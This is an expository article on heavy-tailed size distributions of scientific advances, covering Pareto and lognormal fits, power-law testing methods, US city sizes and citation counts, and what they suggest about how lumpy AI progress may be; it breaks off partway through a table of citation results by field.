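# Heavy-tailed size distributions of scientific and technological advances, and whether AI progress follows them

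## Heavy tails, power laws and the size of an advance

Scientific and technological progress consists of separate advances, such as discoveries, inventions, new methods and, in artificial intelligence, new models. A size distribution describes how common advances of each size are. Researchers have estimated such distributions from citation counts, the money that inventions earn and the history of technologies. The main question is whether progress comes mostly from many small advances or a few large ones. For AI, the answer affects how much warning people would have of a large rise in capability. Nobody appears to have published an accepted fit of a size distribution to gains in AI capability, so conclusions about AI rely on indirect data and comparison with other fields.

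In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, the economist Robin Hanson discusses how "lumpy" progress is, meaning whether it arrives in large chunks or in a slower, steadier stream. He thinks that innovation consists mostly of many small advances, with occasional bigger ones, and that AI is unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much warning.

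The historian Thomas Kuhn divided science into periods of "normal science" and rare revolutions. *Nurturing Breakthroughs* (2007) suggests that if the sizes of discoveries follow a power law, there may be no normal science at all, only revolutions of every size. The paper draws on the Gutenberg-Richter law, which puts slight tremors and great earthquakes on a single curve. If discoveries follow a similar curve, any boundary between increments and breakthroughs would be arbitrary.

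The two pictures are compatible, because a distribution can include revolutions of every size while small advances still make up most of the total. Whether it does depends on a few definitions and some arithmetic.

### The exponential, the Pareto and the lognormal

The exceedance probability of a size x, written P(X > x), is the share of advances larger than x. If 20 papers out of 1,000 have more than 50 citations, the exceedance probability at 50 citations is 2%. The "tail" of a distribution is how this probability behaves when x is large.

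Many quantities have a typical size and a short tail. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives the example of human height. Most adults are near 180 cm tall, and the tallest man on record was only 4.8 times as tall as the shortest. By contrast, the largest American city has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town, by Newman's count.

The usual yardstick for tails is the exponential distribution, which has the exceedance probability

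P(X > x) = e^(−x/s),

where s is the mean. Every further step of length s multiplies the probability by the same factor, about 0.37. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential. Formally, the ratio of P(X > x) to e^(−cx) must have no upper bound as x grows, for any positive c, however small. They warn that usage varies a good deal between fields and that some people say "heavy-tailed" when they mean one particular distribution, the Pareto.

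The Pareto distribution, or power law, has the exceedance probability

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x of at least m.

Here m is the lower cutoff and a is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^a, so at a = 2 advances larger than 2x are a quarter as common as those larger than x. Under a Pareto distribution with a = 2, one advance in 400 is more than ten times the mean, compared with about one in 22,000 under an exponential distribution with the same mean. The probability of an advance more than a hundred times the mean is one in 40,000 under the Pareto and about 4 in 10^44 under the exponential.

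A Pareto distribution also has no characteristic size above its cutoff. The proportion of advances larger than 10 that are also larger than 20 equals the proportion of advances larger than 1,000 that are also larger than 2,000. Newman proves that only the power law has this property, which gives "revolutions of every size" a precise meaning.

Real data seldom follow a power law over their whole range, so a claim of a power law usually concerns only the tail. *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) uses the statisticians' definition, P(X > x) = L(x) · x^(−a), where L varies slowly, meaning that L(tx)/L(x) approaches 1 as x grows, for every positive t. L can be a constant, which gives a pure power law, or a logarithm. The distribution can have any shape below any chosen threshold, so a power-law tail implies nothing about a field's ordinary, mid-sized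 advances.

Many papers quote the exponent of the density (roughly, the height of the histogram), which is a + 1, instead of the tail index a. Newman lists density exponents of 1.83 for the intensity of solar flares and 2.09 for the net worth of the richest Americans, so the tail indices are 0.83 and 1.09.

A lognormal distribution describes a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution. With median M and log standard deviation σ (in natural logarithms), it has

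P(X > x) = 1 − Φ(ln(x/M)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At σ = 1 about two thirds of values lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median, and at σ = 2 within a factor of 7.4. Lognormal quantities arise naturally when many independent factors multiply, in the way that bell curves arise when many independent terms add up.

The lognormal is heavy-tailed but does not have a power-law tail, as *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) notes. On logarithmic axes, a Pareto exceedance curve is a straight line of slope −a, while a lognormal curve keeps bending downward, though the bend can be gentle. At σ = 2, the lognormal's slope is about −0.8 at ten times the median, −1.3 at a hundred times and −1.9 at a thousand times. If the data cover only a factor of ten in size, the curve looks close to straight, and someone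 can easily read a tail index off it.

### What the tail index decides

A smaller tail index means a heavier tail. A Pareto distribution with tail index a and minimum value m has a mean of a·m/(a − 1) when a is above 1, and an infinite mean when a is 1 or less. Its variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite when a is 2 or less.

A quantity can have an infinite mean even though any set of measurements of it has a finite average. Newman points out that anyone can average the solar flares on record and get a finite number. That average does not settle, however, because a longer record is likely to include a flare larger than all the earlier ones, and large enough to raise the average. This continues for as long as the power law holds. If flare size has an upper limit, the true mean is finite, but it is hard to estimate from a record that has not yet come near the limit. Similarly, in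 a field where the sizes of advances have a tail index below 1, the average size of past advances would be a poor guide to the average of future ones, and would probably be too low.

When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the sample average converges slowly as more advances are counted. At a = 1.5, its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of advances instead of the square root, so a tenfold gain in precision takes a thousand times as much data instead of the usual hundred. The sample variance never converges. Newman shows that at a = 1.5 it grows with the cube root of the sample size, so the textbook margins of error, which assume a finite variance, don't apply.

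The tail index a also governs how large the biggest advance is likely to be. If K advances are independent, the probability that all of them fall below some size is the probability for one advance raised to the power K. Setting this equal to one half gives the median size of the largest advance, which for a Pareto distribution with cutoff m is about m·(K/ln 2)^(1/a). With 1,000 advances and a cutoff of 1, this median is about 11 at a = 3, about 130 at a = 1.5 and about 1,400 at a = 1. At a = 1.5 the expected total is 3,000, so an advance of the median largest size is roughly 4% of it. Below a = 1, the largest advance in a long list accounts, on average, for at least a fraction 1 − a of the total, however many others there are.

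*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) applies this formula to machine learning, where researchers try many small changes to a system and report the best result. The paper assumes that the gains in benchmark score follow a Pareto distribution with exponent a above 2, so the typical best result grows as K^(1/a) with the number of attempts K. It uses the Pareto form for its transparency, explicitly does not claim that all fields show it, and does not fit it to data.

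A lognormal distribution has a finite mean and variance at every σ, but its mean can be far above its median. The ratio of mean to median is e^(σ²/2), which is 7.4 at σ = 2 and 90 at σ = 3. At these values of σ, rare large values still account for most of the mean, and a small sample may contain none of them.

### How much of the total the largest advances hold

Lumpiness, in Hanson's sense, concerns shares of a total: how much of all progress comes from the top 1% of advances, say. For a Pareto distribution the calculation is short. A fraction p = (m/x)^a of advances exceeds the size x, and those advances hold a fraction (m/x)^(a − 1) of the total, provided that a is above 1. Eliminating x gives

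share of the top fraction p = p^(1 − 1/a).

At a = 1.5 the exponent is one third, and the top 1% holds 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the total. At a = 3 the exponent is two thirds, and the share is about 5%. Newman applies the same formula to American wealth and calculates that, with a tail index of 1.1, the richest 20% would own about 86% of it. The formula fails when a is 1 or less, because the distribution has no finite mean. In a large enough sample, the top 1%, or any other fixed top fraction, then holds nearly all of the total.

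For a lognormal distribution the share is Φ(σ − z), where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability p. For the top 1%, z is 2.33. The share comes to about 9% at σ = 1 and about 37% at σ = 2, whatever the median. For an exponential distribution the share is p·(1 − ln p), which for the top 1% is 5.6%. These formulas give the following shares of the total:

| Distribution | Top 20% | Top 1% | Top 0.01% |
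|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 52% | 5.6% | 0.10% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 56% | 9.2% | 0.33% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 88% | 37% | 4.3% |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 34% | 4.6% | 0.22% |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 4.6% |
| Pareto, a = 1.1 | 86% | 66% | 43% |

The top 1% of advances holds a much larger share of the total under the lognormal with σ = 2 than under the Pareto with a = 1.5, although the Pareto has the heavier tail. The Pareto's share is larger only among the top one in ten thousand, and few fields have enough measured advances to show this. The Pareto with a = 3 puts less of its total in the top 1% than even the light-tailed exponential does, because every Pareto advance is at least of size m, whereas an exponential distribution includes many advances close to zero. This lower cutoff also makes the formula misleading when applied to a whole field, since it leaves advances smaller than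 m out of both the count and the total.

Knowing whether advances follow a power law therefore does not settle whether progress is lumpy. A power law with a = 3 has no maximum size, yet more than 95% of the total comes from outside the top 1%, much as Hanson describes. The share of progress that comes from large advances depends more on the value of a or σ than on the type of curve. The type of curve matters for extrapolating to advances larger than any so far.

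### The same advances on different scales

Whether the sizes of advances have a heavy-tailed distribution can depend on the scale used to measure them. Suppose that X follows a Pareto distribution with cutoff m and tail exponent a, and let Y = ln(X/m). Then Y exceeds y exactly when X exceeds m·e^y, which has probability e^(−ay). Y is therefore exponential with mean 1/a, and its tail is thin. The logarithm of a lognormal variable is normal, with an even thinner tail.

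In the familiar case of earthquakes, Newman explains that Richter magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the largest amplitude of the motion, so the power law in amplitude is an exponential law in magnitude. A seismologist who treated magnitudes as plain sizes would find no heavy tail in them, although the ground motion would be just as strong.

An algorithmic innovation, meaning a change of method that lets an AI model reach the same performance with less training compute, raises the same issue. If innovations cut the compute needed by a factor X, and X followed a Pareto distribution with m = 1 and a = 1.5 (invented numbers), about 3% of innovations would save more than a factor of 10, and one in a thousand more than a factor of 100. The top 1% of innovations would account for 22% of the sum of the factors, but 5.6% of the sum of the orders of magnitude.

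Whether to add up factors or orders of magnitude depends on the purpose. Savings of this kind multiply, so a threefold saving followed by an independent fourfold saving makes a twelvefold saving. Because only the orders of magnitude add up to the overall gain, someone who wants to divide a decade of progress among its innovations has good reason to use the logarithmic scale. Someone who wants to know what a single innovation does for its users will care about the factor, since a fixed budget now goes that many times as far.

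Writers on AI use several other scales. Citations and money come from the study of science and patents. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) measures a jump by how many years of past progress the same improvement would have needed, which depends on a judgment about how to extrapolate the past. If a measure has been rising by 2 points a year, a jump of 20 points is worth ten years, but if it has been doubling every year, an eightfold jump is worth only three. On an exponential trend, years of progress are proportional to the logarithm of the multiple by which the measure improved, so a Pareto distribution of multiples becomes an exponential distribution of years.

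Gains in percentage points on a benchmark can never have a heavy tail in the strict sense, because scores cannot pass 100% and any quantity with an upper bound is light-tailed by definition. Gains also shrink near the ceiling, whatever the quality of the research, because less headroom remains. You et al. therefore expect the variation in yearly improvements to fall as the best score nears the ceiling. One remedy is to use log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)) for a score of q, which have no ceiling. A rise from 50% to 60% is then a gain of 0.41, and a rise from 99% to 99.5% is a gain of 0.70. Whether the second rise really is the larger advance is debatable, particularly if some of the questions have wrong answer keys.

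Advances in whole models can also be measured in points on an index that combines many benchmarks, or by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. Gains in task length can again be counted in either hours or doublings. Going from one hour to two and going from eight hours to sixteen are each one doubling, but the second gain is eight times as large in hours.

### Three different things called power laws

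A power law is any relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In a footnote, Newman excludes power laws that are not distributions, such as Newton's inverse-square law of gravity. Three kinds of power law appear close together in writing about AI progress, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

The Pareto distribution of sizes defined above gives the relative frequency of large and small advances, but not their order in time. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) derives a closely related power law in waiting times from a model of how new records follow one another. This law describes how long a record stands before somebody beats it, but not the size of the improvement, which may be tiny even after a long wait.

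Improvements that shrink steadily over time can have power-law sizes without any randomness. Suppose that the nth record on some task improves on the previous one by an amount proportional to n^(−b). With b = 1, the second improvement is half the size of the first, and the tenth is a tenth of it. If the first improvement has size 1, the number of improvements of at least size s is roughly s^(−1/b), which is a power law with tail index 1/b. A histogram of sizes cannot distinguish this case from independent draws from a Pareto distribution, so the dates of the improvements are needed to tell them apart. The distinction matters for forecasting because the largest advance may still be to come if the draws are independent, whereas under a steady decline it was the first.

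A neural scaling law relates a model's error to the resources that went into it. For example, error may be proportional to C^(−k), where C is training compute. If k were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would lower the error by about 11%. The law is a smooth curve that describes one method as its scale grows. It doesn't count separate advances, so it can hold exactly whether a field's new methods are all of similar size or one outweighs the rest.

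The scaling law does affect how large an advance looks once it is made. With the same k, an algorithmic innovation that cuts compute needs by a factor of 10 lowers the error at a fixed budget by 11%, and one that cuts them by a factor of 1,000 lowers it by about 29%. A hundredfold difference in compute savings therefore produces less than a threefold difference in error reduction.

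## How a power law is tested: the case of city sizes

City populations are among the oldest claimed examples of a power law, and the data on them are far better than any data on scientific advances. The 2000 US census recorded the populations of 25,359 cities, towns and villages. Economists still argued for years over whether those populations follow a power law, partly because their tests differed greatly in strength.

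### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

The traditional method dates from Vilfredo Pareto's work on wealth in the late 1800s. A researcher plots the frequency of each size on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line by least squares and reads the exponent off the slope. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) explains why this method is unreliable and proposes a replacement.

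They generated 10,000 artificial values from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5 (a tail index of 1.5) and estimated the tail index in several ways. Fitting a straight line to an ordinary histogram gave 0.39, and fitting one to a histogram whose bins widened with size gave 0.19. Either figure would imply an infinite mean, whereas the true mean was three times the cutoff. The standard errors were only 0.05 and 0.02, so a researcher would have had no warning of the error. Fitting a line to the exceedance curve gave 1.49, much closer to the true value. With whole-number data, however, that method gave 1.37 or 1.57, depending on how they built the curve. Goldstein, Morris and Yen (2004), in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, had also found straight-line fits biased and inaccurate in a simple experiment.

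A high R², the share of the variation that the regression line accounts for, is weak evidence of a power law because R² is often high for lognormal data too. The regression's standard errors are also unsound. The formula for them assumes independent, normally distributed noise around the line, but neighbouring points on an exceedance curve are calculated from mostly the same observations.

Small samples make the problem worse. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all above the same cutoff, and plotted the three exceedance curves, which all looked roughly straight. A power law has to look straight on such a plot, but distributions with much thinner tails can look straight too.

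### Estimating the tail index

Clauset and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood, which picks the tail index that would have made the observed data most probable. For n values x₁, …, xₙ above a known cutoff m, the estimate is

a = n / [ln(x₁/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)],

with a standard error of about a/√n. Statisticians know this as the Hill estimator. It works because ln(x/m) has a mean of 1/a under a power law. On the 10,000 artificial values it gave 1.50, with a standard error of 0.02. Whole-number data such as citation counts need a different version of the formula. When Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous version to whole numbers with a cutoff of 1, it gave 3.46 instead of 1.5.

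Suppose a field has produced six advances, of sizes 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 4 and 10, and the cutoff is known to be 1. The logarithms are 0, 0.18, 0.41, 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which add up to 4.97. The estimate is 6/4.97, or about 1.2, and its standard error is 1.2/√6, or about 0.5.

The approximate standard error is crude for so few values. An exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval for a from 0.44 to 2.35. The top 1% of a long enough list of advances would hold nearly all of the total if a were 0.44, and about 7% if it were 2.35. The formula also overestimates a by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 1.0. The estimate also depends heavily on the largest value. If that value were 100 instead of 10, the estimate would be 0.83, and without it the estimate would be 1.9.

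As a rule of thumb, Clauset and colleagues trust an estimate only if it is based on at least 50 values. Even a precise estimate would not show that the data follow a power law, because the formula returns a number for any data. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the data affect the estimate only through their geometric mean. Six advances that all had size 2.29 would give the same tail index of 1.2 as the six above, though nobody would say they follow a power law.

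### The cutoff, the fit and the rivals

Researchers seldom know the cutoff in advance. If they set it too low, the sample includes values that don't follow the power law, which biases the estimate of a. If they set it too high, they discard usable data. In simulations by Clauset and colleagues, the error in the estimate grew quickly as the cutoff dropped below its true value but slowly as it rose above it, so it is safer to set the cutoff too high than too low.

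Researchers have often chosen the cutoff by eye, at the point where the plot starts to look straight. Clauset and colleagues instead fit a power law to the values above each possible cutoff and keep the cutoff whose fit is closest to the data. They measure closeness by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. In their tests, the method worked well with about 1,000 or more values above the cutoff.

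The best-fitting power law may still fit badly, so the next step is to test the fit with a bootstrap. The researcher builds artificial data sets the same size as the real one. If 3% of the real values lie above the cutoff, each artificial value has a 3% chance of being drawn from the fitted power law and a 97% chance of being drawn at random from the real values below the cutoff. The researcher then fits a power law to each artificial set and measures the distance between the set and its fit. The p-value is the share of artificial sets that lie further from their own fits than the real data lie from theirs. About 2,500 artificial sets give a p-value accurate to two decimal places. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

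A high p-value means only that the data are consistent with a power law. With samples of 100, the average p-value stayed above 0.1 even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential distribution.

The last step compares the power law directly with other distributions. For each value above the cutoff, the researcher subtracts the logarithm of its probability density under the alternative from the logarithm of its density under the power law, then adds up the differences. A positive total favours the power law, and a negative total favours the alternative. Vuong's test then gives the probability that a total this far from zero would arise by chance if the two distributions fitted equally well. If that probability is high, the comparison is undecided. In simulations, treating such cases as undecided cut wrong verdicts between the power law and the lognormal to a few per thousand.

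### Results for 24 data sets

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that other researchers had suspected of following power laws. The goodness-of-fit test ruled out the power law for seven of them and left it standing for 17. A selection of the results, with exponents converted to tail indices, shows how varied they were:

| Data | Values | Values above cutoff | Tail index | Goodness-of-fit p | Power law or lognormal? |
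|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* | 18,855 | 2,958 | 0.95 | 0.49 | Undecided |
| Populations of US cities | 19,447 | 580 | 1.37 | 0.76 | Undecided |
| Intensity of solar flares | 12,773 | 1,711 | 0.79 | 1.00 | Undecided |
| Deaths in wars, relative to population | 115 | 70 | 0.7 | 0.20 | Undecided |
| Amplitude of Californian earthquakes | 19,302 | 11,697 | 0.64 | 0.00 | Lognormal |
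| Net worth of the richest Americans | 400 | 302 | 1.3 | 0.00 | Undecided |

Passing the goodness-of-fit test was only weak evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues called the support for a power law good only for the word frequencies, and even there the direct comparison with the lognormal was undecided. They could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24 data sets, the sizes of files that people at a laboratory downloaded from the web. Either curve could describe city populations and citations to scientific papers. They could rule out the exponential for all but three sets. The data therefore showed clearly that most of these quantities have heavy tails, but seldom showed which heavy-tailed distribution they follow.

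The results also qualify some of the examples in Newman's earlier paper. The pure power law failed for earthquakes and wealth. For wealth the alternatives fitted no better, so none of the standard curves describes it well. For solar flares the pure power law passed the goodness-of-fit test, but a power law multiplied by a slow exponential decline fitted significantly better. That distribution has a finite mean, unlike the pure power law fitted to the flares.

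### The rank-size rule

Felix Auerbach in 1913 and George Kingsley Zipf in 1949 described the population of a large city as inversely proportional to its rank. Under this "rank-size rule", the second-largest city in a country has half the population of the largest, the third-largest has a third, and so on. A city's rank is the number of cities at least as large, so the rule is equivalent to a power law with a tail index of 1, which economists call Zipf's law. In the 2000 US census, New York had 8.0 million people, Los Angeles 3.7 million and Chicago 2.9 million. Detroit, in tenth place, had 0.95 million, slightly more than a tenth of New York's population.

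The sizes of a few top cities are weak evidence for or against a power law. Gabaix (1999) calculates in *Zipf's Law for Cities* that even if Zipf's law holds exactly, the ratio of the second-largest city's size to the largest's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. A country whose two largest cities are almost equal in size is therefore not a counterexample.

Gabaix plotted 1991 data for 135 US metropolitan areas, each made up of a central city and its surroundings. The slope of the fitted line implied a tail index of 1.005, with a standard error of 0.010 and an R² of 0.986. Gabaix adds that the regression formula understates the standard error, which is actually closer to 0.1.

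The closeness to 1 is partly due to chance. In *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, Eeckhout (2004) repeated the regression on the metropolitan areas of the 2000 census. The estimate was 0.999 for the largest 135, but 0.85 for all 276 and 1.11 for the largest 67. Researchers had used 135 because the *Statistical Abstract of the United States* happened to list that many.

### The argument over all US places

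Eeckhout was mainly interested in the smaller places, which earlier studies had left out. The new census data covered places of every size, from one with a single inhabitant to New York. The logarithms of the populations closely followed a bell curve with a mean of 7.28 and a standard deviation of 1.75, so he concluded that city sizes are lognormal. Researchers usually based Zipf's law on the 135 largest places, which were only 0.5% of the list.

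A lognormal would also explain why the tail index depended on the cutoff, because its curve steepens towards the largest places. Eeckhout's regressions show this pattern:

| Largest places included | Population of the smallest | Tail index from the slope | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 155,554 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 2,000 | 19,383 | 1.31 | 0.997 |
| 5,000 | 6,592 | 1.13 | 0.985 |
| 12,500 | 1,378 | 0.86 | 0.961 |
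| 25,000 | 42 | 0.53 | 0.860 |

R² is 0.96 for half of all places, even though the distribution is plainly not a power law over that range, so a high R² is weak evidence for a power law. The top two rows of the table are less favourable to Eeckhout, because the slope barely changes between the largest 2,000 places and the largest 135, whereas the slope of his fitted lognormal steepens from about 1.1 at a population of 19,383 to about 1.7 at 155,554.

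Levy (2009), in a comment on *Gibrat's Law for (All) Cities*, objected on these grounds. He argued that the largest 0.6% of places, where more than 23% of the population lives, depart dramatically from the lognormal and follow a power law. The census supports him, since it found nine places with more than a million people, whereas a lognormal with Eeckhout's mean and standard deviation predicts two or three.

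Eeckhout (2009) replied to Levy by defending the lognormal with the Lilliefors test, a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test's 95% band allows the observed share of places below any given size to differ from the fitted share by up to 0.0056, or 142 ranks among 25,359 places. On a logarithmic axis, a discrepancy of 100 ranks looks very large near the top of the list and is invisible in the middle. Eeckhout argued that Levy had mistaken this effect of the axis for a failure of the lognormal, since the largest places all lie within the band.

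That is a fair warning about logarithmic plots, but a margin of 142 ranks puts almost no constraint on the 142 largest places. A country with no cities above a million people, or one with 140 of them, would also have fallen within the band. The lognormal also fails this test when it covers the whole list, since the largest gap Eeckhout reported in 2004 was 0.0189, more than three times what the band allows. He acknowledged then that the fit was not perfect and suggested that such a large sample exaggerates small deviations.

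His complaint about the choice of cutoff is stronger. Someone free to choose where the tail begins can pick the point where the lognormal looks worst. Clauset and colleagues prevent this by setting the cutoff with a fixed rule. For US cities, the rule gave a cutoff of about 52,000 people, with 580 places above it and a tail index of 1.37 ± 0.08. This power law predicts about ten places with more than a million people, and there were nine.

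In their comparison, the power law and the lognormal fitted almost equally well. This doesn't contradict Levy, because they fitted the lognormal to only the 580 largest places, while Levy tested the one that Eeckhout had fitted to all places. A lognormal with a much larger σ can imitate a power law among the largest places, but it would not describe the small towns.

Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, tried to settle the matter with a more powerful test. They took all places above some threshold u and looked at ln(x/u). If the sizes follow a power law, these logarithms are exponential, and the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. If the sizes are lognormal, the logarithms follow the upper part of a bell curve, and their standard deviation is smaller than their mean. The ratio of the two is the test statistic. Among all unbiased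 tests of these two hypotheses, it has the best chance of detecting a lognormal. (For the six invented advances the ratio is about 1, as a power law predicts, but with six values many lognormals would produce the same result.)

The test found no sign of a lognormal among roughly the 1,000 largest places, where more than half of the people in the data live. Among smaller places, it decisively rejected the power law. Malevergne and colleagues put the tail index of the largest places at 1.4 ± 0.1, so they confirmed a power law but rejected Zipf's law.

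They overstate the result slightly by calling it definitive. The test shows that the curve has no detectable bend over the top 1,000 places, but a lognormal with a very large σ would have almost none either. They also give Eeckhout's standard deviation as 1.25, but he reports 1.75. By their formula, a standard deviation of 1.25 would change the lognormal's apparent exponent by 1.5 over a hundredfold range of sizes, making the lognormal easy to tell from a power law. At 1.75, the change is only about 0.75. The test does not use this number, so the error does not affect its main result.

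Together, the studies suggest that the size distribution of US places is roughly lognormal in the body and close to a power law in the tail, with an index of about 1.4. In *The Size Distribution Across All "Cities"*, Giesen and Suedekum (2012) combine the two in one formula, the double Pareto lognormal, which has a lognormal middle and a power law at each end. They report an excellent fit both for census places and for cities that researchers define as clusters of dense settlement.

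Results for other countries look less uniform. Eeckhout cites Kwok Tong Soo (2005), who used regression to compare 73 countries and found that Zipf's law held in 20. *City size distributions are driven by each generation's stay-vs-leave decision* (2024) classed 15% of national distributions as essentially pure power laws. Another 47% deviated from a power law among the smaller cities, and in 23% a single very large city distorted the pattern. The classification is subjective, however, and relies on the kind of visual judgement that Clauset and colleagues warn against.

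### How random growth produces both curves

The economist Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that the growth rate of a thing does not depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law a town of 1,000 people and a city of a million have the same chance of growing by 10% in a decade. Each period multiplies a city's size by a random factor g, so after t periods

ln(size) = ln(starting size) + ln g₁ + ln g₂ + … + ln gₜ.

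With many independent factors, size therefore becomes lognormal. The process never settles down, because σ keeps growing with the square root of t.

Gabaix showed that a small change to this process, adding a floor below which a city cannot fall, turns the lognormal into a power law. He supposes that each city's share of the total urban population either doubles or halves in each period. For the average share to stay constant, the chance of doubling must be one third and the chance of halving two thirds. Most cities' shares therefore shrink, and without the floor nearly all of them would dwindle towards zero.

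The distribution now reaches a steady state above the floor. Suppose there are 600 cities of size 1, 300 of size 2 and 150 of size 4. In the next period, one third of the 600 double, which brings 200 cities to size 2, and two thirds of the 150 halve, which brings another 100. These 300 replace the original 300, which have all doubled or halved. The same balance holds at every size if the number of cities halves each time size doubles, which is a power law with a tail index of 1.

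The exact index depends on the height of the floor. In Gabaix's continuous version of the model it is

a = 1/(1 − floor/mean size).

A floor at a tenth of the mean size gives an exponent of 1.11, and a floor at a hundredth gives 1.01. The process is also reasonably quick. Gabaix's simulations, which used growth rates about as variable as those of real cities, came close to Zipf's law in about seven decades.

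Explaining an index of 1.4 requires a more general model. Malevergne and colleagues describe one in which every city also receives a small random addition in each period, for instance from immigration. The tail index is then the value of a at which the average of gᵃ equals 1. If cities either double or halve in each period, a one-third chance of doubling again gives a = 1, while a chance of about 0.27 gives a = 1.4. A modest change in growth rates can therefore move the tail index from Zipf's value to the one the census data suggest.

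Both models start from Gibrat's law, so growth data do not settle which is right. Eeckhout compared the 1990 and 2000 populations of 19,361 places and found that average growth had no significant relation to size. Growth rates varied more among the smallest places and less among the hundred largest. Gabaix argues that more variable growth among smaller cities lowers the tail index in that part of the distribution.

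A power law can also arise in other ways. In Herbert Simon's 1955 model, each new migrant founds a city with probability p and otherwise joins an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to its population. This produces a power law with index 1/(1 − p). The two models can't be distinguished by the shape of the distribution alone, but Gabaix doubts that real cities follow Simon's model, because the number of cities would have to grow faster than their populations do.

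### Whether the tests are too strict

No real quantity follows a simple formula exactly, so with enough data a strict test will reject any such formula. Eeckhout made this point in defence of the lognormal, and network scientists have had a similar dispute about the power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018), Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset used methods like those above to test whether the number of links per node follows a power law in nearly 1,000 networks. Only about 4% met their strictest criteria, and a lognormal fitted most of the networks at least as well as a power law.

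Voitalov and colleagues replied that such tests require a purer power law than real data ever show. Their looser definition allows the power law to be multiplied by a slowly varying factor. They estimated tail indices with methods from extreme-value theory, which economists have also applied to patents, and concluded that networks with power-law tails are less rare than the strict tests suggest.

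A distribution whose exceedance probability is proportional to (x + 10)^(−1.5) has a power-law tail by the looser definition, but it is not an exact power law above any cutoff. Its slope on logarithmic axes is −0.75 at x = 10, −1.36 at x = 100 and −1.49 at x = 1,000. A strict test with enough data would therefore reject it. Clauset and colleagues discuss distributions of this form and report that their method still appears to recover the right tail index as the sample grows. For such data, the two sides would agree on the index and disagree only about whether to call the distribution a power law.

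No finite set of data can contradict the looser definition, because it leaves the shape open below any chosen size. The strict approach makes a claim that data can contradict. It also requires a comparison with the lognormal, which matters for extrapolation. If a new set of US places were drawn at random from each fitted curve, the chance that at least one would have twice New York's population would be about 20% under the power law of Clauset and colleagues and about 0.1% under Eeckhout's lognormal.

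## Citation counts as a measure of research advances

Citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one, are the most plentiful data on the sizes of research advances, with databases holding them for millions of papers. A paper's citation count measures how often other researchers found it worth mentioning, which is related to the size of the advance it reports but not the same.

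### The most-cited papers

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested in 1965 that citations to the most-cited papers follow a power law, as Brzezinski (2014) recounts in *Power laws in citation distributions*. The physicist Sidney Redner (1998), in *How Popular is Your Paper?*, tested the idea on 783,339 papers from 1981, which had received 6.7 million citations by June 1997. About 47% of the papers had no citations, and the most-cited paper had 8,907. The 19% of papers with more than ten citations received at least 60% of the total.

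His counts give a rough check on the shape of the tail. The last column is the tail index that would account for the drop from each row to the next:

| Citations | Papers with more than this | Implied tail index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 149,948 | 1.2 |
| 85 | about 12,000 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 2,103 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 282 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 64 | |

The index hardly changes above about 85 citations, as expected for a power law. The curve is flatter below that, and Redner concluded that no single formula described the whole range. Fitting a straight line to the top 12,000 papers gave him a tail index of about 2.1, while fits to the histogram gave 1.6 to 1.8.

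Clauset and colleagues later applied their tests to the 415,229 papers in this set that had at least one citation. They estimated a tail index of 2.16 ± 0.06 above a cutoff of 160 citations, which only 3,455 papers reached. If that power law holds, these papers, 0.4% of all those in the set, cited or not, received about 15% of the citations. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.20) and fit the data clearly better than an exponential, but only about as well as a lognormal (p = 0.89 for the comparison).

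Studies of physics papers disagree about which distribution citation counts follow. In *Citation Networks in High Energy Physics*, Lehmann, Lautrup and Jackson (2003) described their data with two power laws. *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007) reports that Redner later studied 110 years of papers in the *Physical Review* journals and found that a lognormal fitted better.

Brzezinski made a much broader comparison. He took 2.2 million articles from 1998 to 2002 in the Scopus database, which sorts them into 27 fields, and counted the citations each received within a five-year window. In the larger fields he used only the 100,000 or so most-cited articles, which is enough to study the tail. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the power law in 13 of the 27 fields. The lognormal fitted better than the power law in 26 fields, and significantly better in ten. The power law came out ahead only in physics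 and astronomy, by a margin that could easily be chance, so it did not significantly beat the lognormal anywhere. Five of the fields show the range of results:

| Field | Tail index | Share of papers above cutoff | Goodness-of-fit p | Power law or lognormal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | 3.69 | 0.1% | 0.90 | Undecided |
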